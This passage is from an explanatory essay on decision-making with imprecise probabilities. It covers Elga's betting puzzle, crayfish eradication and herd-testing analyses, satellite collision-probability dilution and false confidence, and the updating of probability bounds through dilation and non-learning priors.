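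Elga considers several solutions and rejects them all. The person could bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%. But they used a range because the evidence doesn't support an exact figure, so it doesn't support exact betting odds either. Refusing A could narrow the person's range to between 60% and 80%, so that they would accept B. But choosing whether to bet is not evidence about the weather. Or the person could plan to accept B after refusing A, or judge the two refusals together as a sequence. Elga replies that someone who cares only about money faces the same gains and losses from B whether or not they were offered A, so the earlier refusal can't affect what is rational now.

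Philosophers have answered in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Jake Chandler, and separately Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, found a kind of rule that does forbid refusing both bets, and that Elga accepted this in an erratum. The worst-case rule forbids it if the person looks ahead. Someone who has accepted A will also accept B, because this turns a possible loss into a sure gain of $5. Someone who has refused A will refuse B and gain nothing. A person who foresees this accepts A and then B.

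Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, also finds an acceptable rule that solves Elga's puzzle, but then constructs a more complex puzzle that is harder to solve. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong, and that a rule may legitimately permit refusing both bets. According to the encyclopedia, they add that Elga's reasoning would also prove that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong a conclusion.

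The philosophical question remains open, but an operator can avoid the loss more easily than Elga's bettor. An operator who decides on both treatments at a single budget meeting chooses among four packages: neither treatment, only the first, only the second, or both. Treating both causes is £5,000 better than treating neither at every probability, so maximality rules out "neither". Elga's objection to plans also applies less to an organisation, which can write its plan into a budget and, unlike a person who cares only about the next bet, has reasons to keep to it. The risk of this loss is greatest when departments decide separately and nobody adds up the results.

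### Crayfish and cattle

In November 2012, someone in Sweden found marmorkrebs, an invasive crayfish that reproduces by cloning and can spread disease to threatened native species. People removed twelve at once, and a very cold winter followed. By spring 2013 nobody knew whether any had survived. Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021) later reanalysed the managers' decision in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*.

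Experts put the probability that the crayfish were still present at between 10% and 90%. Trial fishing caught none, but it had only a 10% to 50% chance of detecting any that survived. Given this result, the probability of survival was between about 5% and 89%. The managers had six options, and an expert with more than thirty years' experience scored each for its effect on wildlife, how long that effect would last, feasibility and cost. The expert gave only ranges for the relative importance of these four factors.

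| Option | Chance of eradicating surviving crayfish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing and inform the public | 0 | Kept |
| Remove crayfish by fishing | 0.05 to 0.25 | Kept, best worst case |
| Drain the water and remove by hand | 0.3 to 0.5 | Kept |
| Drain, dredge and sieve | 0.4 to 0.7 | Removed by the refined analysis |
| Drain and use a biocide | 1 | Removed by interval dominance |
| Drain and raise the pH | 0.7 to 0.8 | Removed by interval dominance |

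Interval dominance ruled out the biocide, the only method certain to work, because it scored so badly on the other factors. The refined analysis used the same probabilities of presence and detection for every option, much as a difference comparison does, and also ruled out dredging. The managers had done nothing, and as of the 2021 paper nobody had seen the species in Sweden since 2013. Sahlin and colleagues conclude that the analysis supports the managers' decision, but that fishing would have been better.

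Their own figures support fishing more strongly than interval dominance could show. The expert gave fishing and doing nothing identical scores on all four factors, and fishing has some chance of success. Fishing is therefore better at every value of the unknowns, so maximality would have removed doing nothing. However, this result depends on scoring fishing as no more expensive or difficult than doing nothing, which is hard to believe of any real fishing campaign. A slightly lower cost score for fishing could bring doing nothing back as an option.

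Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, consider how many animals customs officers should test in an imported herd of 250. A missed infection costs 10 million, slaughtering the herd after a positive test costs 100,000, and the cost of testing grows roughly with the square of the number tested. The problem is real, but these inputs are illustrative. The main unknown is the probability that an animal is infected, which could lie anywhere from zero to some upper limit.

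| Upper limit on the infection probability | Numbers of tests that maximality keeps | Least worst cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| 0.0007 | 1 to 5 | 5 |
| 0.0015 | 1 to 10 | 10 |

Maximality removes the option of testing no animals only because of a quirk in the cost formula, which assigns a cost of 1,000 to no tests and zero to one test. Without that quirk, maximality would not exclude the option if the infection probability could be zero.

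Troffaes and Gosling also apply information-gap theory, choosing the number of tests that keeps the expected cost below a ceiling for the widest range of infection probabilities. A ceiling of 3 million gives ten tests, the same number that minimizes the worst-case cost when the upper limit on the probability is about 0.0015. They prove that the two methods agree under fairly general conditions, so the analyst has to choose either a ceiling on cost or an upper limit on the probability. In this example, the worst-case rule always picks the largest number of tests that maximality leaves open, and raising the upper limit from 0.0007 to 0.0015 doubles the number of tests.

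## Acting on the upper bound: satellite collision warnings

Satellite operators often have to make decisions with poor data, and NASA has counted how many extra manoeuvres they would make if they acted on an upper bound. Its analysts watch for conjunctions, which are close approaches between a NASA spacecraft and another tracked object. A collision would probably disable the spacecraft and leave debris that endangers others, but a manoeuvre uses fuel, interrupts the mission and can itself go wrong, for example if a thruster sticks.

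Analysts usually discover a conjunction about seven days ahead and update the prediction three times a day. The operator typically has to decide about two days before the closest approach, using the tracking data available by then.

### How analysts compute the collision probability

Hejduk, Snow and Newman describe the standard method for calculating collision probability in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*. The two objects pass so quickly that their paths are almost straight, so analysts need only consider the plane at right angles to their relative motion. In that plane they mark the predicted miss and combine the errors in both objects' predicted positions into one normal distribution. They draw a circle whose radius is the combined radius of the two objects. The objects collide if the true miss is shorter than that radius, so the collision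 probability is the share of the distribution inside the circle. Most operators manoeuvre if this probability exceeds 1 in 10,000.

Let D be the predicted miss, R the combined radius and S the standard deviation of the position error, for now the same in both directions. If S is much larger than R, the distribution has nearly the same height everywhere in the circle. The probability is then about that height multiplied by the circle's area, πR²:

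exp(−D²/2S²)/(2πS²) × πR² = (R²/2S²) × exp(−D²/2S²).

Suppose the combined radius is 10 metres and the predicted miss is 500 metres. The threshold is 100 in a million.

| Position error S | Collision probability, per million |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.02 |
| 200 m | 55 |
| 350 m | 147 |
| 1,000 m | 44 |
| 3,000 m | 5 |

The operator would manoeuvre only if the error lay between about 240 and 590 metres. With a smaller error, the data show that the objects will almost certainly miss. With a larger one, the probability is low because the distribution is so spread out that little of it falls in any one small circle. Analysts call this probability dilution. It begins when S exceeds D/√2, here 354 metres. Above that, worse tracking data lower the computed probability.

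Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, point out that the same mathematics would make sense if the satellite's path were random. If two satellites were on a collision course and a faulty thruster pushed one of them in a random direction, a stronger push would make a collision less likely. Estimating their paths from worse data doesn't make a collision less likely, because it doesn't move either satellite.

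### False confidence

Now suppose the objects are heading for a direct hit. The true miss is zero, but the tracking errors make the predicted miss vary, and it exceeds a given distance d with probability exp(−d²/2S²). The operator stays put if the collision probability is below the threshold α. From the formula above, the chance of this is

2αS²/R².

With α at 1 in 10,000 and R at 10 metres, the operator overlooks 2% of impending direct hits when the error is 100 metres, 8% at 200 metres and 50% at 500 metres. Above 707 metres, the operator overlooks all of them, because even a predicted miss distance of zero gives a probability below the threshold. Real errors are usually much larger in one direction than in the other, and S² is then the product of the two standard deviations.

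Balch and colleagues get matching results for a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, which NASA then used to mark high-risk events. An operator using it would notice 91.2% of impending direct hits when the error is ten times the combined radius, 64.8% when it is twenty times, and none when it is more than about 34 times. They note that satellites are metres across, while position errors are usually hundreds of metres.

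They prove that this is one case of a general problem, which they call false confidence. The false confidence theorem applies to any method that turns data into a single probability distribution for an unknown continuous quantity, provided only that the distribution has no infinitely high peak. For any level of belief, such as 99%, and any frequency, such as 99 data sets in 100, there is some false statement about the quantity to which the method will give at least that much belief at least that often.

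The proof uses a region around the true value so small that the distribution hardly ever puts more than 1% of its probability inside it. The statement "the true value lies outside this region" is false, but it almost always gets a probability of at least 99%, because the probabilities of a statement and its opposite must add up to one. This property, called additivity, is why the theorem applies to any single probability distribution, whichever prior the analyst chose. Low belief in a collision becomes high belief in a miss, even if the belief is low only because the data are poor.

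An assessor can't always avoid such a statement, although a sceptic can object that only someone who already knew the true value could draw such a region. Balch and colleagues agree that nobody would seek out such a statement, but a satellite operator has to judge whether "the satellites will miss", which means that a distance lies outside a small region. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, adds that false confidence also affects statements that look ordinary. The theorem does not identify which statements these are, so an assessor has to check each one, as in the calculation for direct hits here.

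The more serious objection is that a low probability may be correct on average. Hejduk and colleagues compare a diluted event to two cars parked somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not next to each other, although nobody has evidence that they are far apart. The ordinary calculation in effect assumes that, before any tracking, the object was equally likely to cross the plane at any point. If objects do cross at random, about one in 10,000 events with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will end in a collision, however poor the data. The method can therefore be right on average and still give the operator a reassuringly low probability before every collision.

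Balch and colleagues accept that a prior based on how often objects actually collide would let a Bayesian analyst control the collision rate, but they doubt that anyone will have one soon. Satellites that share an orbit, or that steer to avoid each other, do not cross at random.

### Belief and plausibility

Balch and colleagues recommend replacing the single probability with two measures, belief and plausibility. Belief is the degree to which the evidence supports a statement, and plausibility is the lack of evidence against it. The plausibility of a statement equals one minus the belief that it is false, so the two measures behave like a lower and an upper probability.

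To calculate them, the analyst draws a 95% confidence ellipse for the true position. There are three cases.

| Position of the 95% ellipse | Belief in a collision | Plausibility of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of the collision circle | 0 | 0.05 |
| Partly overlapping the circle, or surrounding it | 0 | 1 |
| Entirely inside the circle | 0.95 | 1 |

These match the three outcomes of comparing bounds with a limit. Worse data enlarge the ellipse, so they can move an event from the first row to the second but never make a collision look less plausible. With a predicted miss of 500 metres and a combined radius of 10 metres, the ellipse reaches the circle when the error exceeds about 200 metres, and still overlaps it at 3,000 metres.

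An operator who manoeuvres whenever the ellipse touches the circle will miss at most 5% of impending collisions, whatever the quality of the data. Balch and colleagues also give a version with a separate three-dimensional ellipsoid for each object. If each ellipsoid has 99.9% confidence, both cover their objects with at least 99.8% confidence, even if the dependence between the two sets of tracking errors is unknown. The resulting cap on the collision rate is 0.227%, a worst case that would apply if every conjunction were a real collision course. It can't be compared directly with 1 in 10,000, which is the threshold for the computed probability of a single event.

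The guarantee depends on the errors being normal and unbiased, and on the analyst knowing their sizes. If the stated sizes are too small, the ellipse is too small as well.

### Three rules and their cost

Hejduk and colleagues compared the ordinary rule with two more cautious ones. The first, which Salvatore Alfano proposed in 2005, uses the maximum probability. The analyst keeps the predicted miss and the shape of the error ellipse fixed, shrinks the ellipse until the collision probability peaks, and compares the peak with the usual threshold. In one archived event the ordinary probability was 0.7 in a million and the maximum was 460 in a million, so the operator would manoeuvre only under Alfano's rule. The second rule is to manoeuvre if the 95% ellipse overlaps the circle.

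If a direct hit is impending, the formulas above give the chance that each rule leads to a manoeuvre. The combined radius is again 10 metres, and the error is the same in both directions.

| Position error S | Ordinary probability | Maximum probability | 95% ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| 200 m | 92% | 92% | 96% |
| 500 m | 50% | 52% | 95% |
| 1,000 m | 0% | 17% | 95% |

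The ordinary rule does slightly better than the ellipse when the data are good. With poor data, the maximum probability helps only a little, because it relies on an unreliable predicted miss. Hejduk and colleagues make the same criticism. In their experience, new tracking data change both the predicted miss and the shape of the ellipse, so the calculated peak may not be the real maximum.

In NASA's test, Hejduk and colleagues measured the burden of each rule by counting the diluted events in which it called for action. They used about 11,000 conjunctions from 2017 and 2018, involving twelve spacecraft orbiting at about 700 km.

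| Days before closest approach | Ordinary probability | Maximum probability | 95% ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 75 | 335 |
| 2 | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 3 | 59 | 111 | 378 |

At two days, these come to about 4, 8 and 30 actions per spacecraft. Using 90% or 99% ellipses made little difference. Only 40% to 45% of the events that call for action are diluted, so Hejduk and colleagues estimate that acting on the maximum probability would increase the total number of actions by a factor of about 1.6. By the same reasoning, the ellipse rule would increase the total nearly fourfold at two days.

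The test counted manoeuvres, not collisions prevented, but we can put a ceiling on the benefit if we assume the ordinary probabilities are accurate. One day before closest approach, the ellipse rule adds 302 manoeuvres, each for an event with a collision probability below 1 in 10,000. Together they would prevent fewer than about 0.03 collisions on average, which is more than 10,000 manoeuvres for each collision prevented.

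But Balch and colleagues distrust those probabilities. Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that adding up collision probabilities may not give the long-run frequency of collisions, because the calculation relies on a questionable hidden assumption.

### Which hypothesis should be the default?

Hejduk and colleagues treat the decision to manoeuvre as a hypothesis test, in which one hypothesis stands unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. NASA's default is that the objects will miss, so the operator does nothing if the data are poor. With the opposite default, the operator would manoeuvre unless the data ruled out a collision.

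NASA's analysts defend their default partly by arguing that manoeuvres carry risks and most conjunctions are harmless. They also point to untracked debris. Hejduk and colleagues cite an estimate of 500,000 pieces of at least one centimetre, large enough to end most missions, of which radar tracks about 22,000. Operators launch satellites anyway, accepting the roughly 95% of collision risk that comes from untracked debris. Hejduk and colleagues therefore think it inconsistent to demand a large manoeuvre for an object about which almost nothing is known. They expected a new radar, the Space Fence, to multiply the number of tracked objects by three to ten, mostly with poor data. The radar would add no objects to space, so they ask why it should require operators to avoid more of them.

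Hejduk and Snow (2024) point out in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* that data too poor to show where an object will pass may also be too poor to show which manoeuvre would make the satellite safer. They also warn against adding caution at every step of an assessment, because eventually nobody knows how cautious the result is.

Balch and colleagues call the argument from untracked debris "an ill-advised tolerance to blind risk". An operator can do nothing about a fragment that no radar detects, but with a poorly tracked object the operator knows when and roughly where a collision could happen, and can ask for more tracking. Balch and colleagues recommend requesting more tracking first in most cases and manoeuvring only if the ellipses still overlap when time runs out. Untracked fragments are also present whether or not the operator manoeuvres, so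 they don't affect whether a particular manoeuvre is worth making.

NASA's workload figures are a good reason not to manoeuvre for every ambiguous event, but they don't show that those events are safe. In their table of outcomes, Hejduk and colleagues label a low probability "safe" only when the data are good, and "no conclusion" when the probability is diluted. An operator could keep NASA's default and still record the "no conclusion" events separately, order more tracking for them, and later check how many turned out to be dangerous.

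### Working with the miss distance

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agree that the Bayesian calculation is misleading, but reply that a distribution can avoid false confidence about a collision if the analyst derives it differently. The usual method derives a distribution for the distance from one for the two coordinates of the position. They instead start with how the predicted distance would vary if the tracking were repeated. The result is a confidence distribution, whose intervals are designed to cover the true distance at their stated rate.

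In their example, the combined radius is 2.00, the error is 2.50 and the predicted miss distance is 5.00. The confidence in a collision is 0.222, whereas the Bayesian probability is about 0.05. The objects are actually on course to pass 1.99 apart, just close enough to collide. In simulations with this true distance, the confidence method gave more than 95% confidence in a miss for only 5% of data sets, regardless of how noisy the tracking was. The Bayesian method gave a miss more than 95% probability more often as the noise increased.

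Confidence in a collision is easy to misread, however. With an error of 200 and a predicted miss of 100, it would be 0.88, while the ordinary probability of collision would be about 0.00004. The 0.88 means only that if the objects were about to graze each other, the predicted miss would be 100 or more 88% of the time, so it is closer to a plausibility than to a forecast.

Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues, in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, propose a similar test that allows for unequal errors in the two directions. They calculate a p-value that is small if the tracking data would be surprising for objects on a collision course, and the operator manoeuvres unless the p-value is below a chosen level. They prove that the ordinary collision probability never exceeds this p-value. They compared the two measures on a NASA set of 76,225 real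 conjunctions, with the ordinary threshold at 1 in 10,000.

| Level for the p-value | Flagged by both | Flagged by the p-value only | Flagged by the ordinary probability only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 315 | 11,261 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | 236 | 5,010 | 79 |

Even at the more lenient level, the test flags about 17 times as many events as the ordinary rule. No collisions occurred in the data, so the 79 events that Elkantassi and colleagues call "missed detections" are only disagreements between the two measures.

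Better tracking reduces the number of alarms far more than changing the level does. When Elkantassi and colleagues made all the position errors ten times smaller, the events flagged by the p-value at 1 in 10,000 fell from 11,576 to 1,791. isstracker.pl's *Improved thresholds and SSA accuracy can reduce most satellite collision risk* quotes an estimate by the analyst Dan Oltrogge that typical operators now remove only about 7% of their collision risk. He estimates that they would remove about 75% if tracking became ten times more accurate and the threshold stayed at 1 in 10,000, and 92% if they also adopted SpaceX's threshold of 1 in a million.

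### Current practice

The ordinary collision probability is still the standard. In its handbook for operators, NASA (2026) recommends manoeuvring when this probability exceeds 1 in 10,000 and reducing it to about 3 in a million. It says this threshold has historically balanced safety against disruption to missions. The handbook mentions the method of Balch and colleagues as a more conservative option, and encourages operators to use such methods if these suit their attitude to risk. On its website, NASA says that events above 1 in 10 million already merit attention.

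NASA also recommends a manoeuvre if the predicted miss distance is shorter than the combined radius, whatever the probability. This rule covers a predicted direct hit with a diluted probability, but it seldom helps in practice. With an error of 1,000 metres and a combined radius of 10 metres, two objects on course for a direct hit would have a predicted miss distance under 10 metres only once in 20,000 times.

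The European Space Agency (ESA) also uses probability thresholds. Its guidelines on debris rules set one requirement for an acceptable threshold in general and another for congested regions. According to the contractor GMV (2025), an ESA project called "Decision Criteria Beyond Collision Probability" is studying how to also account for the consequences of a collision.

The French space agency, CNES, has gone further towards acting on an upper bound. As Hejduk and Snow explain in *Satellite Conjunction “Probability,” “Possibility,” and “Plausibility”*, CNES multiplies each object's stated error matrix by factors from 0.5 to 3, calculates the collision probability for every combination, and calls for a manoeuvre if any result exceeds the threshold. To limit the extra work, it raised the threshold, for example from 1 to 5 in 10,000. Testing a range of factors protects against misjudged errors,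 but if the errors are large throughout the range, every calculated probability may be diluted.

Satcat, a commercial warning service, leaves the decision to the operator. Satcat says in its documentation that it identifies diluted events and reports the maximum probability beside the ordinary one. For the archived event above, an operator would see both 0.7 and 460 in a million, and would know that the low figure came from poor data.

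## Updating the bounds when new evidence arrives

A satellite operator who orders more tracking, or a plant engineer who inspects a channel, has to revise the bounds when the result comes in. Under the standard rule, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the analyst discards any distribution in the set that gave the evidence a probability of zero and updates each of the others separately with Bayes' theorem. The lowest and highest updated values are the new bounds.

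New evidence often narrows the range, as 1,000 clean demands did for the standby pump, but the rule does not guarantee this.

### A comparator that widens an exact figure

Suppose a long record shows that channel A is faulty with a probability of exactly 0.01. Channel B is faulty, independently of A, with a probability b between 0.001 and 0.6. (A failure rate between about 0.00000001 and 0.000009 per hour would give this range after 100,000 hours without inspection.) Each channel gives a yes-or-no reading, which is wrong if the channel is faulty, so two faulty channels agree. A comparator reports only whether the two readings agree.

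By Bayes' theorem, "disagree" multiplies the odds that A is faulty by (1 − b)/b, and "agree" multiplies them by b/(1 − b).

| Probability b that B is faulty | Chance of "disagree" | A faulty, after "disagree" | A faulty, after "agree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.91 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.083 | 0.0011 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 | 0.598 | 0.007 | 0.015 |

If the comparator reports "disagree", the probability that A is faulty lies between about 0.007 and 0.91. If it reports "agree", the probability lies between about 0.00001 and 0.015. Both ranges contain 0.01, the exact probability before the report, so either report turns an exact figure into a range around it. Statisticians call this dilation.

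This happens because nobody knows whether a disagreement is evidence for or against A. It counts against A if b is below 0.5, because B is then usually right, and in A's favour if b is above 0.5, because B is then usually wrong. If the upper bound on b were 0.4 instead of 0.6, "disagree" would give a range of 0.015 to 0.91 and "agree" a range of 0.00001 to 0.007. The first range would still be very wide, but a disagreement would always count against A.

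### When dilation occurs

Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993. Pedersen and Wheeler restate its main theorems in *Demystifying Dilation*. If dilation occurs, the fault and each report are negatively correlated under every distribution that gives the new lower bound, and positively correlated under every distribution that gives the new upper bound. Dilation must occur if, for each report, the correlation is negative under some distribution with the lowest starting probability of the fault and positive under some distribution with the highest. When the starting probability is exact, as for channel A, this condition means that each report could count either for or against the fault.

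Dilation can't occur if the fault and the report are independent in every distribution in the set. Pedersen and Wheeler argue that the most sensational examples of dilation seem strange because critics treat two events as independent while using a set of distributions that allows them to be dependent.

Safety analysts are more likely to encounter dilation when the dependence between failures is unknown. Suppose channels A and B each fail with a probability of exactly 0.01, and the analyst assumes nothing about whether they fail together. If an inspection finds that B has failed, the probability that A has failed lies anywhere between 0 and 1. If B works, it lies between 0 and 0.0101. Inspecting B therefore makes the probability for A less precise whatever the result. If the engineers can rule out that one channel's failure makes the other's less likely, the range becomes 0.01 to 1 when B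 has failed and 0 to 0.01 when B works, so finding that B has failed cannot lower the probability that A has failed.

Pedersen and Wheeler also proposed a simple condition meant to identify every case of dilation. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, refuted it with a set built from two distributions. In their example, the probability starts with bounds of 0.25 and 0.63. One report moves the bounds to 0.27 and 0.83, and the other to 0.06 and 0.92. The example meets the condition, but it is not dilation because the first updated range does not contain the starting range. Calculating the updated bounds for each possible report is safer than relying on such a condition.

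More data may not help either. According to *Divisive conditioning* (1997), dilation also appears asymptotically, as the data accumulate, in certain robust Bayesian models.

### Can free evidence do harm?

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, assuming a single probability distribution, using free information before a decision never lowers the expected result. Someone who looks at the evidence first can choose the best option for each possible report instead of one option for all of them, so their average result is at least as good.

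*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows how the result fails for a set of distributions. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and a bet on drawing a black marble from it wins 3 or loses 1. The probability of black is exactly 1/2, so the bet is worth 1 on average. For someone who learns which urn the coin selected, the probability of black ranges from 0 to 1, and the bet is worth anything from −1 to 3. A person who follows the worst-case rule will then refuse the bet and get nothing, so beforehand they would pay any amount below 1 not to learn which urn it is.

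The comparator can put an operator in the same position. Suppose a fault in A costs £1 million, and an overhaul that removes any fault costs £20,000. Without a comparator, leaving A alone has an expected cost of £10,000, so the operator does not overhaul it. After "disagree", the expected cost of leaving A alone could be as high as £910,000, so the worst-case rule requires an overhaul. After "agree", it is at most £15,000, and the operator leaves A alone. If b is 0.6, the channels disagree 60% of the time, and this policy costs about £18,000 on average. In the worst case, the comparator therefore adds about £8,000 to the expected cost, and an operator who followed the rule strictly would pay to have it switched off.

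That would be a poor decision, since the same policy costs only about £230 if b is 0.001. Bradley and Steele attribute the problem to the decision rule and favour a permissive one that, like maximality, excludes only options that a rival beats. They prove that this rule sometimes permits paying to avoid free evidence but never requires it, and add that a sensible person would ignore unhelpful evidence instead of paying not to see it. The operator can do something similar by fixing the response to each report before switching the comparator on.

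According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Roger White objected to dilation in 2010 on different grounds. In his example, a person tossing a fair coin is certain that their probability for heads will go from 1/2 to "anywhere between 0 and 1" when they see how it landed, because an unfamiliar sentence hides which side is heads. White argues that someone who knows what they will believe tomorrow should believe it today, so the starting figure of 1/2 must be irrational.

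The encyclopedia's reply starts from a group of people, which for the comparator could be a committee of engineers. Each has an exact figure for b, and all agree that A is faulty with probability 0.01. When the comparator reports that the channels disagree, the engineers who trust B suspect A, and those who distrust B don't. Each has reasoned correctly. Their views about A now differ because they already differed about B, which had no bearing on A before the report.

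This seems the better view for safety work. The quality of the comparator's report is unknown, so the range of 0.007 to 0.91 accurately describes what an analyst can infer about A from a disagreement. An analyst who kept the figure of 0.01 would in effect be assuming that B is right exactly half the time.

### Other updating rules

In *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, Bradley and Steele explore avoiding dilation by either changing the updating rule or excluding the sets that dilate. In their 2016 paper, they say dilation is not a good reason to abandon the standard rule.

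Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021), in *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities*, compare the standard rule with two others that update only part of the set. Dempster's rule keeps the distributions that gave the evidence the highest probability, and the geometric rule keeps those that gave it the lowest. Applied to the comparator's set, the three rules give the following probabilities that A is faulty.

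| Rule | After "disagree" | After "agree" |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.007 to 0.91 | 0.00001 to 0.015 |
| Dempster's | 0.007 | 0.00001 |
| Geometric | 0.91 | 0.015 |

The two alternatives, Dempster's rule and the geometric rule, give exact answers. But whatever the comparator reports, Dempster's rule puts the probability that A is faulty below 0.01, and the geometric rule puts it above 0.01. A person who used Dempster's rule would pay 1% of the prize for a ticket that wins if A is faulty, knowing they would sell it for 0.7% or less after the report.

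Augustin and Schollmeyer also describe a compromise, which Cattaneo introduced in 2014. It keeps every distribution that gave the evidence at least a chosen fraction of the highest probability that any of them gave it. With a fraction of one tenth, the range after "disagree" narrows to 0.007–0.16, because the rule drops the distributions in which B is reliable and a disagreement is therefore rare. But if B is reliable, a disagreement means that A is probably faulty, so the rule removes the possibility that an assessor should worry about.

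### What the two bounds leave out

The updated set contains more information than its lowest and highest values. Once "disagree" is observed, exactly one channel is faulty in every distribution, so the probabilities that A and B are faulty add up to 1. A system that needs only one working channel is therefore certain to have one. An analyst who kept only the separate ranges, 0.007 to 0.91 for A and 0.09 to 0.993 for B, and multiplied the upper bounds would conclude that the probability of both being faulty could be as high as 0.90.

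The same shortcut is dangerous after "agree". Either both channels are faulty or neither is, so the probability that both are faulty can be as high as 0.015. Multiplying the two channels' upper bounds of 0.015 gives about 0.0002, which is 67 times too low, because the report has made the previously independent channels dependent. The analyst should therefore store the formulas in terms of b, or the list of distributions, and calculate every later result from those.

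The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the same reply to White. The two possible observations lead to the same range for heads but to different sets of distributions, so the person's beliefs depend on which observation is made.

In a safety analysis, dilation appears as a probability range that widens after a check, whatever the check found. Leaving the check out of the assessment would hide a warning. A better response is to test B until the range for its fault probability no longer includes 0.5, after which a disagreement can only raise the probability that A is faulty. If B turned out to be faulty with a probability of at most 0.1, "disagree" would give 0.083 to 0.91 for A, and an overhaul would be cheaper than leaving A alone at every value in that range. Another good response is to send a technician to open either channel. Under either report, finding the state of one channel also reveals the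 state of the other.

### Sets of priors that never learn

Evidence can also leave the bounds unchanged. Suppose a pump is either good, failing once in 10,000 demands, or bad, failing once in 100. It then starts on 1,000 demands in a row. The probability of this is 0.905 for a good pump and 0.00004 for a bad one, so the record multiplies the odds that the pump is good by about 21,000.

An assessor who wants to assume nothing might let the prior probability of "good" be anything from 0 to 1. After the test, the probability can still be anything from 0 to 1. A prior of one in a billion, for example, rises only to about 0.00002. A longer test would not raise the lower bound, because the set always includes priors small enough to leave the final probability near 0. If the assessor can defend a prior of at least 0.01, the same test raises the lower bound to 0.995.

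The Stanford Encyclopedia traces this problem back at least to Levi (1980). Walley was untroubled and regarded a vacuous posterior as the natural consequence of a vacuous prior. Bradley (2022) agrees in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*. The set of all priors includes some under which each successful start makes the next more likely to fail, so nobody who takes those priors seriously can expect to learn from a test.

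Bradley shows that a set of priors can fail to learn even if every prior in it learns. Suppose the analyst uses the priors of the imprecise Dirichlet model but allows any number s of imaginary demands. A prior with s = 1,000,000 and an expected share of failures t = 0.5 still gives a failure probability of 0.4995 after 1,000 demands without a failure. Many philosophers have suggested excluding priors that start close to 0 or 1, but this does not help, because a remaining prior with t = 0.99 and the same s still gives 0.989. Limiting s, as the model normally does, restores learning. Bradley regards the limit as a matter of how cautious a person wants to be, which explains why no argument has settled on one value.

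Even that limit fails if the log may contain errors. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues explain why in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009). The model's set includes priors that are almost certain that the pump fails every time. If the log is perfect, one successful start rules out such a pump. But if one failure in 1,000 is logged as a success, a pump that always fails could produce 1,000 logged successes with probability 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰, and the set includes priors that give every other kind of pump an even smaller probability. Piatti and colleagues conclude that analysts need models that assume slightly more. For the pump, limiting t to at most 0.5 is enough. With s = 2, the upper bound after 1,000 logged successes is then about 0.001, despite the possible errors.

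This failure can look like a shortage of data because the range stays wide, which invites longer testing. Before paying for a test, the analyst should update the set on an imaginary record that is longer and cleaner than any the plant could produce. If the bounds don't move, the analyst has to add a belief, such as the θ of conservative Bayesian inference, and defend it with evidence about similar equipment. Alternatively, the compromise rule can be used to keep only the priors that gave the record at least 1% of the highest probability any prior gave it, which also raises the lower bound for the good pump to 0.995. Augustin and Schollmeyer warn that such rules break Walley's consistency requirements.

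### Bounds that jump

Cattaneo gives an example in which a tiny change in the prior bound on an expected value produces a large change in the updated bound. In an engineering version, an inspector scores a valve's condition as 1 for failed, 2 for worn or 3 for sound, and the assessor states beforehand only that the expected score is at least x. A partial inspection then shows that the valve's score is not 2.

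If x is 2.01, the updated lower bound on the expected score is 2.01. If x is 1.99, the lower bound is 1, which means the probability that the valve has failed could be as high as 1.

The jump occurs at x = 2. An expected score of at least 1.99 allows a distribution with a 99% chance of "worn" and a 1% chance of "failed". Once the inspection rules out "worn", only "failed" is left. With an expected score of at least 2.01, a larger chance of "sound" must offset any chance of "failed", so "sound" is still more likely than "failed" after the inspection.

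Cattaneo admits that the example is artificial. The result of an ordinary Bayesian analysis would not jump, though it too would be very sensitive to the prior if the evidence had been very improbable. The jump happens only if the set gives the evidence a lower probability of zero. When x is 1.99, the set allows that the valve was certain to be worn, which would have made the inspection result impossible. Conservative Bayesian inference has a related weakness when the assessor allows for perfect pumps and a pump then fails.

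A jump may show up as a verdict that changes when someone rounds an input. An analyst can check for one by moving each prior bound slightly and repeating the update, and by calculating the lowest prior probability that any distribution in the set gives the evidence. If that probability is zero or nearly zero, the updated bound depends on distributions that gave almost no probability to what the inspector found. The analyst should then ask the engineers for a minimum probability for the evidence. If they can say that the valve had at least a 10% chance of not being worn, the updated lower bound for x = 1.99 rises from 1 to 1.90, while the bound for x = 2.01 stays at 2.01.

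## Whether to give decision-makers one probability or an interval

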